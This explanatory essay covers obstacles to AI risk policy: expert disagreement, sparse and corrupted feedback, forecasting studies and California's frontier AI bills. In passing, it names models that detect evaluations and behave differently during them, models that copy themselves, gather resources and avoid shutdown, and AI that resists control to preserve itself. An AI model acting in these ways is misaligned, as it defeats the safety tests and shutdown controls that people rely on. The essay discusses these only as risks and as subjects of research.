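# Expert disagreement and corrupted feedback as obstacles to AI risk policy

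## What a policymaker has to judge, and with what evidence

AI risk policy covers the laws, trade rules, company agreements and public bodies that governments use to try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. These harms range from cyberattacks and help with biological weapons to a loss of human control over AI systems, which some researchers think could end in human extinction. Governments have discussed the subject at a series of international summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Most policymakers are not AI specialists. They rely on experts who disagree with one another, and they seldom find out whether a measure worked.

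Jack Clark (2025) described policymakers' predicament in "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", an essay in the 28 April issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 410*. (Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world.) Clark co-founded Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and in March 2026 it announced that he would become its Head of Public Benefit. He therefore has a stake in how governments treat AI companies, though much of what he writes about the companies in the essay is unflattering.

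### Clark's policymaker

Clark asks the reader to imagine a senior policymaker in a major economy. Before she starts work, she has already thought about a land war in Europe, a possible surge in prices, a looming collision between the United States and China, and seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells her that "something akin to god" will arrive in two years, and that everyone will die unless she deals with it now. The visitor compares AI development to civilisation playing Russian roulette without knowing how many chambers the gun has or how many bullets are in it, while someone pulls the trigger every few months.

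Suppose she takes the visitor seriously. She then has to learn about the technology, but her staff have no spare time and she can hardly tell them to drop their work on medical care or jobs. When she consults experts, some tell her that present-day AI is essentially hype. Others think it is a very big deal and want the government not to interfere. Others again think it is quite likely to kill everyone. And all of them think that people with different views have the wrong priors, a prior being the probability someone gives to a claim before looking at the evidence. This is harder to settle than a disagreement about a fact, which the experts could check, because people who reject each other's priors may look at the same fact and still disagree.

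Clark then goes through the policymaker's options and the drawbacks of each. She could restrict access to something, for example with export controls that keep certain computers out of certain countries. A very large industry will then lose money, geopolitical tension will rise, and her experts will complain that she went much too far, didn't go far enough, or should never have acted at all. She could build up the government's own expertise by founding an AI safety institute or moving officials from other departments, but this takes money or people away from other priorities. She could negotiate voluntary commitments with the companies, but they will assign far more people to the talks than she can, and they hold all the good information about the technology. If she gets an agreement anyway, critics will accuse her of selling out to corporate interests. Or she could change the law, which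 requires a broad coalition and a great deal of political capital. Companies will fight the bill or try to bend it to their advantage, and her opponents will scrutinize its consequences for years.

The downsides on this list appear quickly and are visible to everyone, whether or not the move was a good one. A policymaker who extracts a promise from a company will hear that she sold out whether the promise is worthless or valuable, so the accusation doesn't help her tell which she got.

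If she makes all four moves and they work, she will have averted or delayed a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and that only a minority of the rest expected. Clark writes that people will know her as someone who "did something", but that whether it was good "is very hard to know". When she goes back to her visitor and asks, the visitor thanks her, calls her measures the minimum, and adds that since they last spoke the gun has fired more often and now holds more bullets. She asks what she achieved, and the visitor replies that she put more chambers in the gun and bought everyone some time.

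The answer could be true, even if it sounds evasive, but she cannot check it. Suppose a gun has one bullet and six chambers, so it kills on one pull in six. If somebody adds a second bullet, the risk rises to one in three. If she then adds six empty chambers, it returns to one in six. She has halved the danger, but the risk is the same as it was at the start. To see what she achieved, she would have to compare this risk with the counterfactual, the one-in-three risk had she done nothing. She can observe neither risk, only whether the gun went off.

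### Three obstacles

In June 2025 a pseudonymous LessWrong forum member, Noosphere89 (2025), in *Difficulties of Eschatological policy making [Linkpost]*, recommended Clark's essay and summarized it as saying that each group of experts considers the others wildly wrong, that a policymaker gets little feedback on anything she does, and that "the feedback may be corrupted". Noosphere89 thought this explained much of why governments respond to existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) with measures that feel far too small. The first two points come from Clark. The third is Noosphere89's addition, since Clark's essay does not use the word "corrupted", and Noosphere89 did not say what would corrupt the feedback. All three obstacles need definitions, and the third also needs a fuller explanation.

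Mutual distrust means that each group of experts thinks the others' judgement or motives are unsound, and so gives their testimony little weight. In ordinary disagreement, two doctors can differ over a diagnosis while each still treats the other's opinion as a reason to look again. Mutual distrust removes that reason, and a policymaker who shares any of the suspicion loses most of what she could have learned from the experts.

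Feedback is sparse when a policymaker can link too few outcomes to a policy to tell whether it works. A road-safety official can count thousands of crashes a year and compare one stretch of road with another. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened has no past cases to count and no second world to compare with ours.

Feedback is corrupted when the party a policymaker is judging, or the method of assessment, distorts the signal so that it looks much the same whether or not a measure works. A company that designs the test of its own product could distort the signal on purpose, but distortion can also happen without cheating. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors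 such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly differed from those of the more reliable versions, so someone who saw only the scores would have missed the change.

Seth Herd, a reader, objected under the linkpost that none of this is a reason to give up on policy, because opinion can change fast. By his estimate, the idea that everyone should stay at home to avoid COVID went from crazy to consensus in about two weeks. Noosphere89 expected opinion to change when serious job losses came, and argued for having credible policies ready, because governments pass policy most urgently in a crisis. Both may well be right about the politics. But a crisis makes people willing to act without making them better informed about which policies would work, and it leaves very little time to find out.

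### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice a government faces when good evidence is slow to arrive. Acting too early may entrench a measure that does nothing, or even does harm, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Their report drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

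They trace the dilemma to two sources. One is incomplete science, since developers cannot always predict what a new model will do and researchers often cannot explain why it produced a given output. The other is that developers know the most, because they see what went wrong in training and how the internal tests turned out, but have commercial reasons to keep much of that to themselves. Slow public institutions and competition between companies make things worse even where evidence exists. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

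The evidence about policy itself is no better. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well existing ways of managing AI risk work in practice, partly because so few developers report incidents or monitor what happens after release. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty scientists and other experts, similarly found in July that dozens of governance instruments are already in use but "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Dickinson (2026) put the number of frameworks and ethical guidelines at more than 40 in *AI explained*, an article for the UN's news service. The panel also wrote that companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share.

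The panel nevertheless judged the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its members pointed to harder and more realistic tests, methods for examining the inner workings of models, and monitoring of how systems behave once the public is using them. These would all help a government learn what AI systems do. They would help less in judging whether a particular law or agreement made any difference, because that requires estimating what would have happened without it.

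The dilemma also rests on the assumption that a government that waits will eventually get the evidence it is waiting for. Whether waiting helps depends on what kind of evidence arrives. The dispute over California's AI bills is largely about how much evidence a law needs.

### How much she learns: a worked example

Bayes' rule tells a policymaker how far a piece of evidence should shift her belief in a claim. She states her belief as odds, so that a probability of 50% becomes odds of 1 to 1, and then multiplies:

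odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 4 raises the policymaker's estimate from 50% to 80%, while a ratio near 1 barely changes it, however impressive the evidence may sound. The examples below start at 50% and treat a measure as either working or not, which is a simplification. All the numbers are invented to compare the three obstacles, and they imply nothing about any actual policy.

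The first problem is sparse feedback. Suppose a measure, if it works, cuts the chance of an AI disaster from 3% a year to 1%, a reduction that would delight most safety regulators. A policymaker is 50% confident that it works, and then a year passes without a disaster. The probability of such a year was 0.99 if the measure works and 0.97 if it doesn't, a ratio of about 1.02, so her confidence rises to 50.5%. After ten such years, it is about 55%. If nothing else changed, she would need 68 disaster-free years to reach 80%.

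She would learn more from a disaster, which is three times as likely if the measure fails as if it works. Her confidence that the measure works would drop to 25%. So the only event from which she would learn much is the one the measure is meant to prevent, and even then she might have had a working measure and bad luck.

Quiet years don't bring the experts closer together, either. After the same ten quiet years, a sceptic who started at 10% would be at 12%, and an enthusiast who started at 90% would be at 92%. Both would have reasoned correctly, but they would still be 80 percentage points apart.

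Instead of waiting, she could ask an expert. Suppose he endorses 80% of the measures that work and 20% of those that don't. If he endorses hers, the ratio is 4 and her belief rises from 50% to 80%. She has learned as much from one conversation as she would from 68 quiet years. Now suppose she thinks there is an even chance that he would endorse the measure regardless, because of who employs him or what he has already said in public. Then the probability of his endorsement is 0.9 if the measure works (half of 1 plus half of 0.8) and 0.6 if it doesn't (half of 1 plus half of 0.2). The ratio falls to 1.5 and her belief rises only to 60%. Her suspicion removes two-thirds of the gain, even if the expert is entirely honest.

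A second endorsement from the same camp barely helps if the same bias would explain both. It raises the policymaker's belief from 60% to 61%, whereas two experts whom she trusted, and whose mistakes were independent, would have raised it to 94%. An expert who speaks against his supposed bias is more informative. If the man she suspects of endorsing everything opposes the measure, the bias cannot explain his objection, so her belief falls to 20%, exactly as it would if she had never suspected him. For the same reason, Clark's remark that companies try to bend new rules in their own favour is stronger evidence from a company's co-founder than it would be from a campaigner.

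A policymaker who cannot wait 68 years, and does not know whom to believe, can do what most regulators do and look for signals that come more often than disasters, such as incident reports or test results. This is a sensible way to deal with sparse feedback, but the signals often come from the company she is trying to judge.

Here the claim changes slightly, from "the measure works" to "this AI system is safe". Suppose that 95% of safe systems pass a test and only 20% of unsafe ones do. If a policymaker is initially 50% confident that a system is safe, a pass raises her confidence to 83%. If the test is corrupted so that 80% of unsafe systems also pass, a pass raises it only to 54%. Safe systems still pass at the same rate, so she couldn't tell from their results that the test has stopped working.

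### Why repeating the test may not help

Repeating a weak test enough times gives a policymaker strong evidence, provided that the runs have independent errors. Ten passes in a row on the corrupted test would then raise her belief from 50% to 85%.

But the errors of a corrupted test usually have a common cause. Suppose that three-quarters of unsafe systems share some feature that gets them through every time. Perhaps the developer trained them on the test questions, or perhaps they show evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises a test and may behave differently during it. The remaining quarter pass 20% of the time, as they would on a sound test. Together that makes 80%, so on a single run nobody could tell the two situations apart. They separate when she repeats the test:

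| Passes in a row | Sound test | Corrupted test, independent errors | Corrupted test, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 96% | 59% | 54% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 70% | 51% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 85% | 44% |

The figures show her belief that the system is safe, and the last column ends below the 50% at which she began. The first few repeats remove the unsafe systems that the test can catch, and the rest will always pass. Safe systems fail one run in twenty by accident, so only about 60% of them pass all ten runs, compared with 75% of the unsafe ones. Ten passes in a row are therefore weak evidence that the system is unsafe. Under the more favourable assumption that a safe system which passes once will always pass, her belief levels off at 56%. Either way, she gains almost nothing from the nine further runs.

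*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this pattern in cases unrelated to AI. In one, archaeologists in Britain want to know whether a Roman pot they dug up was made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in the clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, so they repeat it. One pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element on purpose, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence in a British origin rises until the fifth positive result in a row, then gradually falls back to 50%, because each further positive in an unbroken run makes it more likely that the pot came from that workshop.

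The second case Gunn and colleagues examine is the police line-up. Using error rates from experiments, they assumed that a small share of line-ups are biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence of guilt than three. They connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and freed the defendant if all of them found him guilty.

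Repeating a test can still help. In the example of the pot, confidence eventually recovers and approaches certainty if the test can still distinguish British clay from Italian, even slightly, in the contaminated pots. But a test that fails for different reasons would help more than another run of the old one. To choose such a test, the policymaker has to know how the old one fails, which is harder to find out than its results. The researchers who produced the line-up figures staged the crimes themselves, so they knew who was guilty and could count the mistakes. People who test AI models seldom know the correct answers in advance. To measure how often unsafe systems pass, they would need systems that they already knew were unsafe and that resembled the ones they were worried about.

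## Forecasters and AI researchers who could not settle the size of the risk

The obvious remedy for mutual distrust among experts is to have them talk to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried this twice with AI risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), 169 people took part. Some were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, but participants rarely persuaded one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster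 at 0.38%.

Some readers suspected that the two sides disagreed because the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying, and others that it was because the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. If either explanation was right, more and better conversation should have brought the two sides together.

### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how the institute tested this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The other eleven were people whom the organisers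 expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them, and the organisers found others among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Because the organisers chose the two groups for their disagreement, the gap between them does not show how opinion is distributed among experts in general.

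An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk. Everyone then argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side. Both were asked to summarise the other's position. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum when the tone turned combative. Most of the sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

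At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate contributed little to even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the way governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Policymakers might be encouraged that these three thought government action was making the world safer, though the three had only seen governments begin to act and had no results to judge by.

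Ignorance of the other side's case cannot explain much of the gap either. In a survey at the end, the concerned participants could explain the sceptics' main arguments that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The sceptics could explain that progress was fast, that nobody knew how to make advanced AI reliably share human aims, and that competition might make developers careless. Most participants said they were satisfied with the other group, although three of the eleven concerned ones were not. But neither group had a reason to defer to the other. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the two groups "largely do not trust one another's analyses".

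This happens in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to put in either group. Those scholars could often run a study together and learn where each theory held, whereas nobody can run an experiment that would settle the forecast for 2100.

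### What would change their minds

The participants therefore spent much of their time looking for what they called cruxes, questions that would have answers by 2030 and that would shift people's estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising, each participant estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was yes.

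The question that did most to narrow the gap was whether an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. The median sceptic thought this 1% likely and the median concerned participant 25%.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the effect on one fairly typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so they would be further apart. If it doesn't, Yael would fall to 19.4%. Both think the second outcome is more likely, so they should expect the answer to narrow the gap between them, but only by about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake if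 METR found the abilities, rising from 0.1% to 1%, but thinks that result is very unlikely.

Some concerned participants said a positive finding would make them less worried, because it would mean the tests were catching dangerous abilities in time. Others expected it to make them more worried, because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought. In the terms of the worked example with Bayes' rule, these participants disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. People who differ only in their priors will move in the same direction in response to evidence, and enough of it will bring their estimates together. If they also disagree about whether the evidence should raise or lower their estimates, more of it may move those estimates further apart.

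Each camp would be swayed by people on its own side. One of the most informative questions for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would halve their risk estimates by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic said of these researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me". The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds.

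This can be reasonable rather than tribal. If someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, something has probably happened to cause it, and the organisers thought this explained most of the effect. But a policymaker who belongs to neither group cannot follow both.

The median concerned participant thought it 80% likely that by 2030 AI models would have to be tested before release, while the median sceptic thought it 10% likely. Neither group's median estimate of catastrophe depended on whether this happened, so a legislator who got testing into law shouldn't expect either group to revise its estimate. This doesn't show that they considered testing useless. Most participants seem to have asked themselves what kind of world would pass such a law. It might well be one in which AI had become frightening, and that added danger could offset the benefit of the tests.

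### A closer match over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over a longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
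| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' medians do not add up, which can happen when medians come from separate questions, but the two groups still appear to hold different views. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They differed over what would follow and how soon. The median concerned participant predicted that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic predicted 2450.

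The 30% and 40% figures are limited evidence of agreement, because two people can give the same total while one is thinking of extinction and the other of widespread misery, and nobody has a track record of forecasting events centuries away. But the figures do suggest that the sceptics took the risk seriously. Several of them regarded their own forecasts as alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They mostly disputed how soon the harm might come, which matters a great deal to a policymaker choosing between an emergency measure and a slow one.

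The rest of the disagreement seems to rest on assumptions more basic than those about AI. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of the AI risk debate into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The forecasters had fixed their definitions in advance, and both sides thought a catastrophe would be terrible, so the argument was largely about causes. The sceptics thought extinction required a long chain of events, each of which had to happen, while the concerned thought the same of survival. Suppose the chain has five steps, each with a 50% chance of following the last. The chance of completing it is then about 3%. Applying this to extinction gives a 3% risk of extinction, while applying it to survival gives a 97% risk. Which is right depends on whether humanity survives or goes extinct by default, and the participants had no agreed way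 to find out.

### Did the better forecasters belong to one camp?

A policymaker could reasonably give more weight to one side's long-term forecasts if that side had been much more accurate about recent events. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts for them. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Across the whole group, accuracy was not significantly related to how dangerous people thought AI, or anything else, would be by 2100.

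The experts did better on AI itself. Both groups underestimated how quickly it would improve, but the superforecasters did so by more. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts gave them 24.6%.

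The experts' probabilities were between two and four times as high as the forecasters' on each of the four questions. All four depended on the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. The combined likelihood ratio in the experts' favour is therefore probably closer to the ratio for a single question than to the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent questions would give. This evidence supports the experts' view of how fast AI improves, but the two camps in the collaboration already agreed that very powerful AI would arrive this century. Faster progress should worry a sceptic who was relying on a long wait for such AI, but it is much weaker evidence against one who expects people to stay in control.

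The scores support combining forecasts, since the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But it didn't clearly beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. Combining also helps less when the answers are far apart. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while their geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 1.5%. A policymaker's combined estimate would therefore depend almost as much on the method she chose as on the experts.

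The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and the underestimates have continued. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

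In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI model would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

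Events like these seem to change people's estimates. Over nine months, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological impact, and the gap between their averages roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 points. That is more convergence than eight weeks of argument produced. However, the scale measures how much AI will matter, so the two groups could agree on it and still disagree about extinction. Most people in both groups expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

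### Do the unworried simply know less?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether differences in what experts know explain their disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, two-thirds of them academics, and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and they tended to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control and develop a drive to preserve itself.

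Many respondents knew little about safety research, and 63% had at most heard the phrase "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system would have reason to protect itself and gather resources because both help achieve almost any goal. Those who knew the terminology were more worried. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

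Learning about AI safety may make people take the risks more seriously, but the correlation cannot show this, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is probably have a higher opinion of astrology than average, but that is not evidence for astrology. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also had only a modest correlation (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

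The most worried respondents were slightly *less* familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. Inferring that they worry because they don't know how the systems work would be no better than inferring that sceptics are unworried because they lack knowledge. The adversarial collaboration is a more direct test, because the sceptics there did the reading, questioned the specialists and could explain the case for concern, and they still finished with a risk estimate of 0.12%.

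Surveys also give very different impressions depending on the question. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. In another survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their chief worry. These results are compatible, since a researcher can think extinction worth some concern and still worry more about fraud or surveillance. But a lobbyist on either side can mislead a policymaker about what the field believes by citing one accurate figure.

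There is more agreement about what to do. In a 2024 survey, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, discrimination and other areas about 27 ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI. Large majorities thought that many of them would help. Support was especially high for reporting safety incidents and for independent audits and risk assessments before release. This is useful to policymakers, who have to choose measures rather than probabilities. But the experts were mostly judging measures they had not seen tried, and their agreement is a poor substitute for results when they all lack the same evidence.

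### Five ways to choose an expert

In a 2001 article, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other when she cannot judge the subject herself. Philosophers call this the novice/2-expert problem. Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their past record.

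Goldman thought a layperson who can't follow the technical arguments could still notice who answers objections and who dodges them. This works best when one side argues badly. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides understood the objections and had replies to them, and neither side had won after 80 hours of listening.

The number of experts who hold a view is useful evidence only if they reached it somewhat independently, which is why a second endorsement from the same camp adds so little. The surveys don't show how respondents formed their views. In the collaboration, one side had links to a single funder's network, and most of the other side came from a single forecasting community.

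No degree makes someone an expert on whether humanity will survive, but at least three kinds of expertise are relevant. Engineers know how present AI systems work, safety researchers know the arguments about future ones, and superforecasters know how often confident predictions fail.

In Field's survey, industry staff averaged 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Each group's answer suited its employers, but people also choose their employers, and someone who thinks AI may kill everyone is more likely to go into safety research. The groups were small, with about 18 people in one and 10 in the other. A policymaker who discounts everyone with a stake will have few people left to ask.

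That leaves track records, which Goldman considered especially promising. A layperson who knows no astronomy can still check whether a predicted eclipse happens. But the predictions about AI that have been resolved so far do not show which camp is more accurate, and the most important prediction cannot be resolved in time to be useful.

A 2024 article in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis* objects that using these criteria itself takes expertise. The programming forecast illustrates the problem. GPT-5.2's 33% looks bad for the panel, but a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had solved one each and three between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. To score the experts' record, a policymaker would have to decide whether to measure the improvement from one or from three, and would probably want to ask an expert.

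The objection can be taken too far, since a layperson needs no training to find out who pays someone's salary or to see that a forecaster has been wrong ten times in a row. But Goldman's criteria are less useful in this dispute, because they are good at exposing quacks and most of the people involved would pass.

### Why so few of them say "I don't know"

The experts may be more certain in public than in private. In *I Don't Know* (2020), the economist Matthew Backus and the political scientist Andrew Little explain why this might happen, using a mathematical model of an expert who wants to look competent.

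In the model, some questions are solvable and others are impossible. A good expert can solve the first kind and recognise the second. A bad expert can't solve either, and can't tell whether the question is impossible or he lacks the skill. The policymaker doesn't know which kind of expert she has. If she can never check his answers, admitting ignorance makes him look like a bad expert, so he guesses.

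Backus and Little show that waiting to see who was right often fails to make experts honest. When a question is impossible to answer, the good expert is no more likely to guess correctly than the bad one, so a later check gives him no special reason to be honest. It helps to have independent reviewers check whether the question could have been answered. If they can establish that nobody could have known the answer, anyone who gave a confident one is shown to have been guessing, and the good expert, who saw that the question was impossible, can safely say so.

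A forecast of extinction by 2100 gets neither check in time, so the model would lead us to expect a good deal of false confidence from experts with reputations to protect. Participants in the adversarial collaboration were often frank, perhaps because Rosenberg and colleagues quote them only under aliases. One called a forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and another admitted to working completely outside their expertise. They may also just have been modest. A policymaker could still easily act on the model by asking a separate group whether anyone is in a position to know the answer before asking the experts for it.

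### Should policy use the numbers at all?

In their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways of arriving at a probability. Insurers count similar past cases, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out a species like ours. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid with a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third way is personal judgement, which they consider too weak a basis for restricting what people and companies may do.

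They add that a good forecasting record doesn't make the judgement reliable, because ordinary tournaments reveal little about skill at estimating very small probabilities. For example, suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters and another gives 0.1%. If none of the disasters happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only about 2.5, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

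The best reply is that a policymaker has to judge the risk whether or not she states a number. If she does nothing, she is acting as if the risk is too small to justify action, and stating a number at least lets others challenge her. The number may not need to be precise. A sceptic in the collaboration thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

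This reply is convincing for measures that impose little burden. If incident reports are easy to file and would be useful against fraud and hacking anyway, the decision to require them is the same whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the existential risk were negligible. The reply is much less convincing for a measure such as a long halt to AI development, which would give up large benefits and might be justified at 20% but not at 0.12%. The two medians differ by a factor of more than 160, and writing them down makes that gap obvious but does not make either of them more reliable.

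### Who could form a consensus?

Governments have mostly responded to the disagreement by commissioning descriptions of it. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes what researchers know about AI risks and where they disagree, but does not recommend policies. For example, it records that some experts consider loss of control a serious danger and others consider it implausible. This is an honest way to handle a divided field, and it protects policymakers from anyone who claims that the science is settled, but it leaves them to decide how to deal with the disagreement.

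In *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani distinguished between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it, and found that nobody was doing the third. He proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, take on this role, using lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He rejected the objection that AI researchers disagree too much for this to work.

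Whether he is right probably depends on what they try to agree on. The adversarial collaboration is discouraging, since 22 cooperative people with moderators and two months could not agree on the size of the risk. The survey of mitigations is more promising. A joint statement on which incidents companies should report, or on what makes a test sound, would be useful to policymakers.

NeurIPS would also have to persuade people who don't already trust it. Most of the people Field contacted had published papers at the conference, and 70% of the academics who replied had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. A worried safety researcher could dismiss their consensus as the view of people who hadn't read about the subject, much as the sceptics were prepared to dismiss the five alignment researchers. If the organisers invited enough safety researchers to prevent this, they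 would have to expect sceptics to dismiss the consensus instead.

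## California's frontier AI bills and the dispute over how much evidence a law needs

California's legislators had to act without a consensus among researchers. Many of the world's leading AI companies have their headquarters in the state, and in 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to stop frontier models from causing mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill also written by state senator Scott Wiener, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious accidents. Between the veto and the signing, researchers argued about how much evidence of a danger a government needs before it legislates against it.

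### Who fought over SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents, including cases in which a model acted on its own and made a disaster more likely. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

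The bill divided some of the best-known people in the field, so their credentials gave the governor little help in judging it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio backed the bill, and in a letter with two other professors they called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. LeCun opposed it and described existential risk as an illusion pushed by "delusional think-tanks". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the boom in neural networks, warned that the bill would damage academic research and open-source software.

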